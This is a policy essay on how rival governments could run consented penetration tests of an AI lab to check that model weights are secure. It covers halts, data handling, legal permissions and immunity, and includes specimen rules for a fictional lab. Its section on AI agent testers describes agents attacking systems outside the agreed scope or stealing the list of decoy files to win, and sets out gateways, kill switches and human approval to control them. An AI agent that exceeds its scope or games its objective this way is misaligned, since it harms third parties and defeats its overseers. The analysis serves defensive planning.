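Under CBEST, the control group can order a temporary halt at any time if it fears damage or disruption. EU rules let the head of the control team suspend a test that threatens data, equipment or important services. If the test can't continue otherwise, the testers and defenders may finish it together with the authority's approval, and that time still counts towards the 12 weeks. Counting it is reasonable for a bank that wants to learn, but a verifying state should count only the weeks when the test was secret, because it wants to know whether a thief could get past defenders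 who aren't expecting one.

The testers may also come across a real intruder. Scarfone and colleagues advise them to report it immediately and leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. They want the rules to specify who can restart the test. A foreign intelligence service that found a third country's spies inside a rival's lab would be tempted to watch them for a while before reporting them. The rules should therefore set a deadline for reporting, such as one hour. This is one of the few clauses that improve the host's security more than they endanger it.

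Either government should be able to halt the test without giving reasons, because damage could occur while they argued about whether to stop. A host could abuse this by calling a halt whenever the testers get close to the decoy. To discourage this, halts could be excluded from the time allotted for the test, and the report could list each halt with the systems the testers were working on at the time. If the halts added up to more than, say, ten days, the verifying state could declare the test incomplete. An incomplete test is no evidence that the lab is secure, and the host should not be able to record it as a failed attack.

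Detection should not automatically end the test. In one alternative, which practitioners call "catch-and-release", the testers carry on after the defenders catch them. A real thief might lose all access once detected, so the report should separate what the testers reached before detection from what they reached after it.

### What the testers may copy and keep

Testers should take no model files out of the lab except the decoys, but they will also see passwords, private messages, network diagrams and perhaps research code. The EU regulation requires testers to delete the passwords and keys they obtained, tell the firm which accounts they compromised, and store and dispose of other data securely. Scarfone and colleagues warn that test data would give an adversary a "blueprint and roadmap" for attacking the organisation. They recommend encrypting the data and keeping it apart from everyday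 networks. Some organisations cut off outside testers' access to the data after the final report, and a member of the organisation's staff should then check that none remains on the testers' machines.

That check works for a contractor with a few laptops. No intelligence service would let a rival inspect its computers, and even if it did, the host couldn't know whether a copy existed elsewhere. The testers could work in a guarded building in the host's territory, on machines that never leave it and that the host destroys afterwards. But, as in a joint team, they would be reluctant to use their best tools where the host could watch. A building in a third country would expose those tools less, if both sides can find a country they trust. The rule also applies only to machines. An experienced tester will remember how the network fits together, and nobody can check a promise never to use that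 knowledge against the lab.

Tools raise the same difficulty in reverse, because the verifying state risks exposing its own secrets. Scarfone and colleagues suggest examining each tool before the test, sometimes by reviewing its code, and describing the authorised tools in an appendix to the rules. A state that relied on an undisclosed software flaw would then have to reveal it. The two sides could instead agree to describe only the type of each tool and to ban programs that spread by themselves. Even then, the defenders might capture a tool and study it, so the testers would bring only tools they were willing to lose. The risk of capture may weaken the attack more than any of the host's other protections, and it would do so even if the rules didn't mention it.

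The EU regulation's cleanup rules require testers to remove backdoors and other malware, shut down the channels they used to control it, and use kill switches tied to the scope and dates of the test. The host can confirm that the software it knows about is gone, but not that it has found everything. The lab should therefore use clean copies to rebuild every machine the testers entered. Rebuilding takes money and some working days, but it does not make the test less realistic, because the attack is already over.

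### Repairs and reports

After an EU test ends, the testers have four weeks to report, and the defenders have ten weeks to write their own report and replay the attack with the testers step by step. Once the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. If everyone uses the full time, the plan arrives more than 18 weeks after the attack ends and more than 30 weeks after it began. The plan gives the cause of each weakness, the person or department responsible for fixing it and an expected completion date, but the regulation sets no common deadline for the repairs.

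That is far too slow for an AI lab whose rival has found a way to the weights, because the rival's intelligence service could use it the same day. Scarfone and colleagues want testers to report critical weaknesses immediately. But if the lab fixes the weakness at once, the test may stop there and leave everything behind it unexamined.

The Bank of England lets a firm fix serious flaws that turn up while specialists are still studying the firm, and the testers can later simulate those flaws as if they were still open. A verifier-run test could do the same for flaws found during the attack itself. The testers would report a critical route within 24 hours, the lab would close it, and the control group would give the testers the access they had just lost. The testers could no longer find out whether the defenders would have noticed the intrusion in time, but they could test everything beyond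 that point.

The lab should make the repairs itself, because the visitors should not be allowed to alter its defences. The testers then have to return to check the repairs. Scarfone and colleagues note that a test team can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. A short return visit limited to the routes that worked the first time would be enough, and the defenders could know about it.

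The case is harder when the weakness is in a commercial product that thousands of other organisations also use. Only the maker can repair it, and the verifying state may have good reasons not to tell the maker. At a minimum, the testers should tell the lab where they got through so that it can put another barrier there.

Each government also needs to know what it will be told at the end. The certificate that an EU authority issues after a test gives the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and a few other details, but it does not have to state whether the testers reached their targets. Such a certificate can confirm that a bank has done its duty, but it would be useless to a verifying state. The summary that the bank sends to its own authority is a better model. It lists the targets reached and missed, the paths and techniques used, the leg-ups, what the defenders detected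 and why attacks succeeded.

A full summary of the test would also be a guide to breaking into the lab. The Bank of England tells firms to remove personal information and technical details, such as network addresses, system names and configurations, before sending CBEST reports to the regulator. Rival states could redact their summaries in the same way and give the host the complete version. If the verifying state's own service runs the test, it already knows what was removed, so redaction only limits how many people in that government learn it. Redaction protects the lab much more when a contractor runs the test.

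### What the financial schemes take for granted

A British or European bank answers to the authority that orders its test, so that authority can settle disagreements about the test. In CBEST, the British scheme, the regulator starts the process, agrees the scope with the firm, sees the results and supervises the repairs. EU officials approve the scope, the control team and the attack plan, and they can block the choice of testers. Two rival states have no authority above them to settle their disagreements about a test.

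The financial schemes also rely on professional discipline. CBEST testers need accreditation from the Bank of England and membership of CREST, an industry body with an enforceable code of conduct. A firm that suspects its testers of manipulating the process must report them to CREST. Testers must report a firm to the regulator if they suspect it of excluding vulnerable systems, warning its defenders or pressing the testers for a favourable result. The EU normally requires outside testers to have insurance against misconduct and negligence, and references from at least five earlier jobs. An intelligence service would have no insurer and could not realistically provide references from its earlier work.

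EU tests can cross borders. The authority of the bank's home country decides which other national authorities to involve, and they have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test manager. Firms in the same group that share computer systems can have a joint test even if they are in different countries. One authority leads the test and makes all the necessary decisions, and the certificate helps authorities in other countries recognise the test without repeating it. These arrangements work because the same regulation binds everyone involved.

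CBEST can also involve regulators from outside Britain, which is closer to what rival states would face. Foreign authorities take part only if they consent, and those with their own testing schemes must agree with the British side on the process and responsibilities before the first meeting with the firm. The result counts as a CBEST test only if it meets the scheme's minimum criteria. Two rival states could likewise negotiate minimum criteria and refuse to recognise any test that didn't meet them.

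However, those regulators all want the bank to be secure. A verifying state wants a rival's lab to keep out thieves, but it may be happy to keep a way in for itself. Neither rival is likely to let the other lead the test. The most they can do is set different voting rules for different decisions. Both governments would have to agree to widen the scope or add a technique, while either could stop the test alone. A neutral referee could decide simple matters of fact, such as whether a captured file matches the decoy's fingerprint, but could not force either side to accept the answer or repair anything.

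### Rules for AI agents

The discussion so far assumes that testers can read an exclude list and have something to lose if they ignore it. An AI agent has no career or reputation at stake, and it may attack many machines before anyone reads what it did.

Automated tools much simpler than agents can already do damage or reach systems outside the test. Scarfone and colleagues warn that many programs for finding flaws include tests that overload a machine, which can do harm when inexperienced people run them. They also warn that an active scan of wireless devices can reach a neighbouring organisation's equipment. Unlike a scanner, which a person points at a target, an agent picks many of its own targets.

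Even a small error rate per run can become a large risk over many runs. If each run of an agent has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something outside the agreed scope, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 18 per cent in 20 runs (1 − 0.99^20) and about 87 per cent in 200. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, but a verifying state might well run hundreds of agents. Copies of the same model may also share faults, so several could go wrong at once.

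The network therefore has to enforce the scope, since instructing the agents is not enough. All of their traffic should pass through a gateway that blocks every address not on the agreed list. Before the test, people who did not set up the gateway should check it by trying to reach a forbidden address from an agent's machine. The control group should see a live copy of the traffic, because a government that took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked a foreign company would struggle to explain the delay.

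An agent told to capture a decoy may also find that the quickest way is to steal the record of which files are decoys, so the control group's and the referee's computers have to be out of the agents' reach. Agents should communicate with one another only through channels that people can read, and the rules should limit how many agents run at once.

The kill switch should stop the agents automatically unless a person on each side renews their permission, perhaps every hour. This is safer than relying on somebody to notice a problem. A person should also approve the first attack on each new machine. These rules make the test slower and more cautious than an attack by a thief's agents, which would have no gateway and no supervisor. The loss of realism is serious, but without the rules one government's software could break into companies that never agreed to the test.

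An agent also records everything it reads. Its transcripts could contain many of the lab's internal documents, and the verifying state could use them to train a better attacker. The rules should treat transcripts as copied data, keep them on the test machines, and forbid both sides from training models on them. The host could enforce these rules only if the agents ran somewhere it could inspect.

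### Specimen rules for a fictional lab

Alder Labs is an imaginary company in the host state. It keeps its best model in two data centres of its own and rents machines from a cloud company for email and office work. The cloud company has not consented to the test.

1. Alder places a working decoy model in its training, research and public-service systems. The test succeeds if the testers take out a tenth of any decoy. If they take less, the report gives the amount. They may not copy Alder's real weights.
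2. The testers may attack any system that Alder alone owns or rents. The rented cloud machines, the control group's computers and eight named safety systems are off limits. Alder gives a reason for each exclusion. The control group answers questions about scope within 24 hours.
3. The testers may trick staff and use undisclosed software flaws. They may not threaten or bribe anyone, damage equipment, interrupt the public service or use programs that spread by themselves.
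4. Twenty testers attack in secret for 12 weeks, starting on a date that the verifying state chooses within a 52-week window. Alder may block four weeks in advance.
5. The control group has eight members, four from each side. They include an official who can hold back the host's security agencies and one who can call off the testers. Nobody else at Alder knows the date.
6. The testers give the control group a fingerprint of each day's log. Those who enter buildings carry a signed letter.
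7. If the testers are stuck at the end of week four, Alder gives them an ordinary employee's account within 48 hours. At the end of week eight, it gives them an administrator's account.
8. Either government may halt the test at once. The clock stops during a halt. After ten days of halts in total, the verifying state may declare the test incomplete.
9. The testers report a real intruder within one hour and leave the affected systems alone until both governments agree to resume.
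10. All captured data stays on machines in an agreed third country. Officials from both sides watch the destruction of those machines 30 days after the final report. Alder rebuilds every computer that the testers entered.
11. The testers report any critical route within 24 hours. Alder closes it within seven days and gives the testers equivalent access for the rest of the test. They return within six months to check the repair.
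12. Both governments learn which decoys the testers reached, what help they had, when the defenders noticed them, and how many halts and exclusions there were. Only the host receives addresses, system names and configurations. Neither government publishes anything without the other's consent.
13. The testers may run up to 50 AI agents behind a gateway that both sides have checked. The agents stop after one hour unless a member of the control group from each side renews their permission. A tester approves the first attack on each new machine. If an agent reaches an outside system, all agents stop, and the two governments notify its owner within four hours.

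## Obtaining legal permission for one state to attack another's lab

The specimen rules for Alder Labs would bind only the two governments that signed them. A local police chief, a cloud company or the lab's customers could still try to have the testers arrested or take them to court. The testers need permission from several authorities, and one authority may not accept what another has permitted.

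Two American penetration testers had a state body's permission in 2019, but a county sheriff arrested them anyway. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired their employer, the security firm Coalfire Labs, to test its computers and buildings. It authorised physical tests at five locations, according to De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*. The written rules of engagement let the testers pick locks if they did no significant damage, as Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* reports. On 11 September they set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse, and county deputies responded. Six officers told them they were free to go, writes their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The sheriff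 then arrested them for burglary, although state officials had confirmed the test, according to Slashdot's *After Six Years, Two Pentesters Arrested in Iowa Receive $600,000 Settlement*.

The two men spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors later reduced the charge to trespass and dropped it in January 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared Of All Criminal* (2020) attributes the affair to miscommunication between the courts and the local police. The sheriff also denied that the state's courts could let anyone break into the building, which the county owned. The testers sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

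The testers had genuine written permission, but it did not protect them because the people who gave it had no authority over the man who arrested them. A foreign intelligence officer whom the police found in an AI lab at night would be in a much worse position.

### Consent between governments

International law has no settled rule against breaking into another country's computers in peacetime. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes two views. Under the first, an intrusion is unlawful only if it amounts to intervention in the other state's affairs, and anything milder is unfriendly but lawful. Under the second, a milder intrusion can still violate that state's sovereignty. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook on how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the second view, but states that it gives only the opinions of the experts who wrote it, not those of any government.

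A verifying state that held the first view might think it needed no permission to attack a lab from its own territory. It would still need permission to send people. Most of the Manual's experts thought that government agents violate a country's sovereignty if they carry out a cyber operation while physically there without its consent. Private ownership of the lab makes no difference to this, because a state's sovereignty covers private as well as public infrastructure, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 23* explains. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.)

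If the host consents, the two governments don't have to settle which view is right. Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) states the general principle. When one state validly consents to a particular act by another, the act doesn't wrong the consenting state as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. The underlying obligation remains in force, and the consent sets it aside only for that act. Rule 19 of the Tallinn Manual applies the principle to cyber operations, as does a 2024 Czech government paper quoted in CCDCOE's *Circumstances precluding wrongfulness*.

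Some states already invite foreign military specialists onto their networks. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101 Hunt Forward Operations* (2022) describes teams that go to partner countries at their request and search for intruders alongside local staff. Task & Purpose counts more than 50 such deployments in 24 countries, and reports that the teams took samples of malicious software home with the partner's approval. These deployments show that a government can consent to foreign access to its networks and set conditions on what the visitors take away. But these are defensive missions in friendly countries, so they are weak evidence that a rival would consent to an attack.

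Consent has to come from someone with authority to give it, and who that is depends on the rule. For example, only the head of a diplomatic mission can let the host country's officials enter the mission. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, there was a dispute about whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government could. Neither an AI lab nor the governor of California can consent on behalf of the country. For a test this important, the central government should sign the consent.

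The government must also express its consent, since nobody may presume that it would have agreed if asked. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate that consent. A verifying state that planned from the start to leave a backdoor would arguably have obtained the host's consent by fraud. Ordinary bargaining does not invalidate consent. If state A offers to cap its training runs in return for permission to test state B's labs, B is under pressure but still has a free choice.

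### Going beyond the consent, or losing it

The International Law Commission reads consent narrowly. Letting another state's commercial aircraft fly over your territory doesn't permit flights carrying troops, and accepting foreign troops for a fixed period doesn't permit them to stay longer. By the same reasoning, testers allowed into a lab's network for 12 weeks would have no permission to be there in week 13.

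Breaking a condition doesn't always put an act outside the consent, though. Visiting troops who fail to pay the agreed rent have broken their agreement, but they haven't become an army of occupation. The agreement about the lab should therefore say which terms are limits on the consent and which are conditions. An attack on a forbidden server should fall outside the consent, while a log that arrives a day late should only breach the agreement. Otherwise the host could treat the late log as proof that the whole operation was illegal.

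CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* sets out the rule that a state is responsible for its agencies' actions even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the verifying state can't escape responsibility by blaming its team. The same goes for outsiders who exercise governmental authority for the state, so hiring a contractor may not help. If the verifying state relies on consent in a dispute, it would normally have to show that it had consent and stayed within it. This gives the visiting testers a strong reason of their own to keep complete logs.

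Consent from the host state doesn't cover systems in a third country. If Alder had a data centre in Norway, the testers would need Norway's permission to attack it. Testers can easily overlook this, because a network address that belongs to the lab can lead to a machine anywhere.

The host may also withdraw its consent during the test. In a 2005 case about Ugandan troops in the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to their presence at any time and without special formalities. A treaty that promised the verifying state a full 12 weeks of testing might restrict that freedom, and the two sides could then argue about whether the withdrawal broke the treaty. It would be better for the treaty to let the host withdraw at any time and to specify the consequences, such as releasing the verifying state from its own commitments.

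Testers might still have hidden programs on dozens of machines when the host withdraws consent, and shutting them down means connecting to the lab again, now without permission. The agreement should keep consent in force for a short period, perhaps 48 hours, solely so that the testers can shut down and remove the programs under the host's supervision.

### American law

Consent between governments doesn't suspend the host's criminal law. The German government states the usual position that a state keeps the right to regulate and judge people who carry out cyber activities on its territory. The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which criminalizes many kinds of access to a computer "without authorization". According to the Congressional Research Service, the maximum penalties range from a year in prison for simple trespass to life if intentional damage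 causes a death. Attempts and conspiracies are crimes too, so the officials who plan a test need protection as well as the people who carry it out.

The Act's exception for government work doesn't cover foreign agencies, such as those of China or Britain. PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an unofficial summary that follows a release of the code from the present Congress, says broadly that the Act doesn't ban lawful government investigative, protective or intelligence work. The wording in the *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* is narrower, covering only law enforcement agencies of the United States, its states and their subdivisions, and "an intelligence agency of the United States".

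A joint team might try to use the exception by putting an American agency in charge. The agency could say that the test was its own protective activity and that the foreign members were helping. That claim is plausible if the agency really directs the work. It's much less plausible if the foreign service chooses its own targets and reports to its own government, but that is the version of the test a verifying state would trust.

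The lab's written permission is a better basis, since the Act depends on authorisation and the lab can authorise access to its own computers. The limits of that permission matter because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or folders that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. A tester who opened a folder on the exclude list could therefore commit a crime under the Act, while one who misused the contents of a permitted folder might not.

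The lab can't release government secrets on its own authority, because only the government can clear a foreigner to see them. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015) makes it a separate offence to obtain information that the government protects for reasons of national defence or foreign relations, where the intruder has reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation. If American agencies help to design a lab's defences, some of the documents on its network may well be secret.

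Other federal laws apply to the same visit. The Economic Espionage Act punishes taking trade secrets without authorisation to benefit a foreign government, so the lab's permission also helps here. Section 951 of title 18 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. Accredited diplomats and publicly acknowledged officials are exempt, but testers on a secret mission would hardly count as publicly acknowledged, so someone would have to notify the Attorney General or Congress would have to create an exemption.

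Wiretap law is harder to satisfy, because testers inside a network may capture messages and passwords in transit. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires everyone's consent for confidential communications. A lab can consent for itself but not for employees in a private conversation, such as one about a medical appointment. The rules could forbid live interception and let testers read only messages already stored on the lab's own systems. The federal law on stored messages exempts access authorised by the service's provider. However, the test would then leave out one way that real thieves collect passwords.

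A treaty alone may not protect the testers, because treaties often need a statute to take effect in American law. The Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty which doesn't operate as domestic law on its own can't bind state courts until Congress legislates. Every American state also has its own laws on computer crime and burglary. Unless an act of Congress clearly overrides those laws, a county sheriff could arrest the testers even if the president had signed the treaty, just as the sheriff in Iowa arrested testers whom the courts had hired.

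Such an act could also deal with a lab that refuses to take part. The 1998 law that implements the chemical weapons treaty in the United States requires the owner's consent or a warrant before foreign inspectors can enter a private factory. A warrant to hack a company for 12 weeks would raise harder constitutional questions than a warrant to inspect a factory, so American labs would have to volunteer, at least at first.

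### Chinese law

China's 2021 rules on critical information infrastructure explicitly cover penetration tests. Article 31 requires permission for any test that could endanger such infrastructure, according to DigiChina's translation, *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021). The permission can come from the national cyberspace authority, the public security ministry, the government department responsible for the sector, or the operator itself. Anyone who tests a basic telecommunications network must also report the test to the telecommunications authority beforehand.

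Under this wording, a Chinese lab could authorise a test of its own systems without asking a ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the rule more strictly, as a ban on testing without prior approval or authorisation from the competent authorities. The article's wording supports the looser reading, but a foreign intelligence service would be foolish to rely on it.

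The verifying state may not know whether the article applies. The regulations cover important systems in sectors such as telecommunications, energy and defence technology, and other systems whose failure or loss of data could gravely harm national security. Government departments decide which systems qualify and tell the operators. A leading AI lab's systems could well qualify, but the regulations don't mention AI, and the departments need not tell a foreign government what they have decided. The verifying state should ask the public security ministry for approval in any case.

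Under these rules, an intrusion that doesn't amount to a crime carries up to 15 days' detention in grave cases, and fines of up to 1 million yuan. China amended the Cybersecurity Law, on which the regulations are based, and raised a number of fines from January 2026. The criminal law is a greater danger to the testers. Article 285 provides up to three years in prison for people who violate state rules by breaking into computer systems in state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology. Approval under the 2021 regulations ought to mean that the testers aren't violating state rules, which is another reason to have it in writing from a ministry.

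Sharing the testers' findings poses a bigger legal problem than the break-in itself. Article 30 of the regulations allows the authorities and security firms that help protect critical systems to use what they learn only for cybersecurity, and bars them from disclosing it illegally. A Chinese contractor on a joint team would need clear authority before reporting to a foreign government.

China's rules on newly found software flaws are stricter. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The same rules forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. If British testers found a new flaw in a Chinese-made router at a Chinese lab, they would break the rules by describing it in their report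 to London, but the maker would have to report it to the ministry within two days of learning of it. If the testers instead brought their own undisclosed flaw and the defenders caught them using it on that router, the maker would have the same duty to report, and the verifying state would have revealed the flaw to its rival.

China also widened its Counter-Espionage Law in 2023 to include cyberattacks by foreign spy agencies on state bodies, critical information infrastructure and organisations that handle secrets. The definition makes no exception for attacks that the victim has agreed to. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, allows organisations to give state secrets to foreigners only through official procedures. Read literally, these laws would make the proposed test espionage.

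The State Council, China's cabinet, could change the 2021 regulations alone, but it can't override the statutes. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can change statutes and ratifies important treaties, so it could approve the agreement and the legal exceptions together. China might therefore find the formal steps easier than the United States would, if its leaders wanted the test.

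### A British comparison

British law comes closer to allowing such a test. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access to a computer is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access and no consent from anyone who does. A British lab's written consent would therefore cover its own machines, whatever the testers' nationality.

The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to assist a foreign intelligence service in its activities in the United Kingdom, but it gives people a defence if they acted under an agreement or arrangement to which the United Kingdom was a party. Parliament probably had cooperation between allies in mind, but the wording would also cover an agreement with a rival. The defence applies only to that offence, so the testers would still need protection under other laws. It is still a useful model for an American or Chinese statute, because it ties the protection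 to a government agreement, which can then set the technical details.

### Companies, staff and customers

A lab cannot waive the rights of another party, such as its cloud provider, and a government can do so only if its own law allows it. Large cloud companies already let customers test the systems they rent, within published limits that usually protect the provider's own equipment and other customers' data. The companies wrote those limits for ordinary security firms. A lab that invited a foreign intelligence service under the standard terms could easily break its contract, and the testers might be committing a crime against the provider.

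The lab, its government and the cloud company should sign a separate agreement. The company will want to know which of its machines the testers may access, who pays if they crash one, and whether the company itself can stop the test. Its strongest reason to refuse is that it might lose other customers by letting a rival state's hackers near shared equipment, even if nothing went wrong.

Software suppliers have less to fear from the test but may still object. Many licences forbid reverse-engineering, which testers do to find flaws. The lab can ask its main suppliers to waive the clause, but asking all of them would be impractical, so testers will probably work mostly with programs that are covered by a waiver or that the lab wrote itself.

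Employees are in a weaker position to refuse. Many have agreed to let their employer monitor their work accounts, but that is different from agreeing to let a foreign intelligence service read them. Telling employees just before the test would spoil it. The lab can instead put a general notice in its contracts saying that authorised testers, including some from other governments, may see what is on its systems. It should renew the notice every year so that the timing doesn't reveal when a test will happen. Private phones and home networks should stay out of scope, because an employee's consent to let a foreign state into them would rarely be freely given.

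Labs hold customers' personal, medical and commercial information, often under a promise of confidentiality, which is an obstacle to authorising a test. The United States added another in April 2025, when Justice Department rules took effect that restrict deals giving China and several other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rules exempt official government business and transactions authorised by an international agreement, so a test might qualify if the agreement explicitly authorised it.

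It would still be wiser to keep customers' data out of the test. A thief of model weights doesn't need it, so excluding it makes the test only slightly less realistic. The lab could encrypt the records with a separate key or move them off the machines that hold the decoys. If testers came across any, they would have to stop reading and tell the control group.

### Export controls on what testers learn

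American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If a Chinese tester in California reads a controlled document about the design of a computing cluster, the law treats that as an export to China. The lab would need a licence from the Commerce Department, and the licence would have to cover categories of information because nobody can predict every document a tester will open.

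In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Two governments planning a test several years ahead shouldn't assume that the law on model weights will stay the same. They can avoid part of the problem by using an already published model as the decoy, since American export rules generally don't apply to published material.

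The testers' tools can need export licences too. Since 2022, the United States has controlled the export of some software for breaking into computers. An American contractor that tested a Chinese lab would probably need a licence for some of its tools, whereas an American government agency would have wider exemptions. China has an Export Control Law and a list of technologies, including some in AI, that companies need permission to export. Each state would need a standing licence for the test, and it should cover the final report as well as the visit.

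### Immunity from prosecution

A promise not to prosecute is the simplest protection but also the weakest, and a tester who may face a decade in prison should want more. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy hardly fits testing by an intelligence service and doesn't bind prosecutors in individual US states, and the next Attorney General could change it.

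International law protects the verifying state better than its staff. Franchini, a legal scholar, notes that state immunity shields states from other countries' courts. An officer who enters a foreign building and copies files has a much less certain defence, and countries do prosecute one another's spies.

The host could register the testers as technical staff of the verifying state's embassy, which would give them immunity from criminal prosecution even for acts unrelated to the test. The host could expel a tester who attacked a hospital but couldn't try him unless his government agreed. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have similar protection while they do their work, but they belong to an international organisation whose director can waive it. Here the decision would rest with a rival government, which would rarely hand over its own officer.

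The agreement that governs NATO forces abroad offers a better model. When soldiers commit an offence in the course of official duty, their own country has the first right to try them, and the host has the first right in most other cases. Under a similar agreement for lab tests, the host would give up prosecution for anything within the rules of engagement but could prosecute a tester who deliberately went beyond them. The verifying state would handle discipline for honest mistakes, such as attacking a machine whose address was wrong on the agreed list.

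When the two governments disagree about whether an act was deliberate, the test should stop and the tester should leave the country while they settle it. Detaining the tester would turn a legal dispute into a diplomatic one. Some host states won't accept this. They may reasonably fear that a spy could steal the real weights and get home before anyone checked his logs. An exception for taking real weights out of the lab would address that fear and still protect ordinary testers.

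Testers who never enter the host's territory are less likely to be arrested, but they still need written immunity. Without it, the host could charge them in their absence and have them arrested when they travel to a third country.

### Paying for damage

Consent makes an act lawful but doesn't determine who pays for the damage. If the testers ruined a training run, the loss might be roughly as large as the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The lab would struggle to recover the money in court because the defendant would be a foreign state.

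Suing a foreign state over hacking is hard, as an American case shows. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia under the Wiretap Act for infecting his computer with spyware and recording what he did on it. American law lets people sue foreign states for some injuries suffered in the United States, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that this applied only if the whole wrong had taken place there. It rejected his claim because the hacking had begun abroad. If a remote test from abroad accidentally damaged a company, the company could lose a lawsuit for the same reason.

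Under the agreement on NATO forces, when a visiting force damages a third party's property in the course of official duty, the host country handles the claim as if its own forces had done the damage. If the visitors alone were responsible, their government repays 75 per cent and the host bears the rest. If the same rules applied to a lab test that did $40 million of damage to a cloud company, the company could claim from the host without suing anyone abroad, and the verifying state would pay $30 million and the host $10 million.

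Rival states may not trust each other to repay losses. The verifying state could deposit an agreed sum in a third country before the test and recover what remained after a year. Under a separate contract with the lab, the host government should compensate it for damage within the rules and then claim from the deposit. The verifying state should pay for all damage outside the rules. A host that had to bear a quarter of the losses from damage within the rules would also have a reason to list forbidden systems accurately.

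### Getting permission without giving the test away

More people learn about the test each time the testers seek permission. The control group for Alder had eight members, but ministers, export officials, lawyers at a cloud company and perhaps members of a legislature would have to approve something before those eight could start. If all of them knew the date, the defenders would probably learn it too.

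Most of the people who must approve a test don't need to know its date. A legislature can authorise a class of tests in a public law, a cloud company can accept a general clause for tests that its government approves, and an export authority can grant a licence that lasts for several years. The control group then issues a short confidential order that names the lab and the weeks of the test, so outsiders would know only that such tests happen.

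Local police are the remaining difficulty. If they know about the test, they may behave differently around the lab, and if they don't, they may arrest the testers, as the sheriff did in Iowa. The law could set up a national duty officer whom any police force can call at any hour, with the power to order the testers' release. Police would know that the office existed but not when a test was under way. This would be stronger than the signed letter with a telephone number, because the person who answers would have authority over the one making the arrest.

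| Permission needed | Who can give it | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| To attack a lab on the host's territory | The host's central government | Treaty or other written agreement between the states |
| To attack machines in a third country | That country's government | Separate agreement with it |
| To enter the lab's own computers and buildings | The lab, and the landlord if it rents | Contract; in the United States, a statute to override conflicting state law |
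| To test critical infrastructure in China | The operator or a competent authority; preferably the public security ministry | Written approval under the 2021 regulations |
| To act for a foreign intelligence service in the host state | The host's legislature; in the United States, notice to the Attorney General may be enough for one offence | Statute |
| To see state secrets or take details of unpublished flaws abroad | The authorities responsible for them, or the legislature where the law forbids it | Official clearance or statute |
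| To attack rented cloud machines | The cloud provider | Contract |
| To read employees' messages | The employees, and in some places everyone they write to | Contract and notice; statute for live interception |
| To see customers' data | The customers, within the limits of data protection law | Contract and statute; better left out of the test |
| To take controlled knowledge or tools across a border | The export authorities of both states | Licence under a statute |
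| To be safe from prosecution | The host's legislature, on terms that both governments agree | Treaty, with a statute to give it effect |
| To have damage paid for | Both governments, and the lab for its own losses | Treaty for outsiders; contract for the lab |

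## Keeping a permitted attack from being taken for a real one

A national duty officer can order the police to release a tester, but that won't help if the host's security agencies catch the testers first and respond without calling anyone. Those agencies would also have more reason for alarm than the police, because the testers do work for a foreign intelligence service.

### How a test could start a crisis

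The most likely problem is that competent defenders detect the permitted attack and take it for a real one. Suppose an analyst at the lab notices an odd login and traces it to a program that nobody there installed. The lab sends the program to the national cyber agency, whose specialists recognise the verifying state's work. A minister then hears that a rival is stealing the country's best AI model. The government might expel diplomats, publicly accuse the rival or break into the servers that control the attack. Investigation dispels most false alarms, but it makes this one more convincing, because every finding is correct and the investigators don't know that their own government gave permission.

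A third state whose spies learn the test dates could use the test as cover, breaking in during the same weeks with tools that resemble the testers'. Hackers have forged this kind of evidence before. The malicious code that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated the work of North Korean hackers, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. During a lab test, such a forgery could lead the host to blame the verifying state for a real theft. The control group could also mistake the thief for a tester and tell the defenders not to worry.

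The host may still suspect the verifying state after the test ends. Suppose that four months later the lab finds a hidden program on a server, and the testers' logs don't mention it. The testers may have left it on purpose, forgotten to remove it or had nothing to do with it. The host can't tell which, and the verifying state can't prove its innocence. The verifying state would also be the first suspect in any later theft from the lab, because its testers know a way in.

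The testers may also run into a real intruder. The specimen rules for Alder require them to report one within an hour, but a report would embarrass the host if the intruder works for its own security service and is secretly watching the lab. It would expose the testers' colleagues if the intruder works for another branch of the verifying state's intelligence that doesn't know about the test. An intruder who notices the testers might also wipe some machines to hide the intrusion, and the host would probably blame the testers for the damage.

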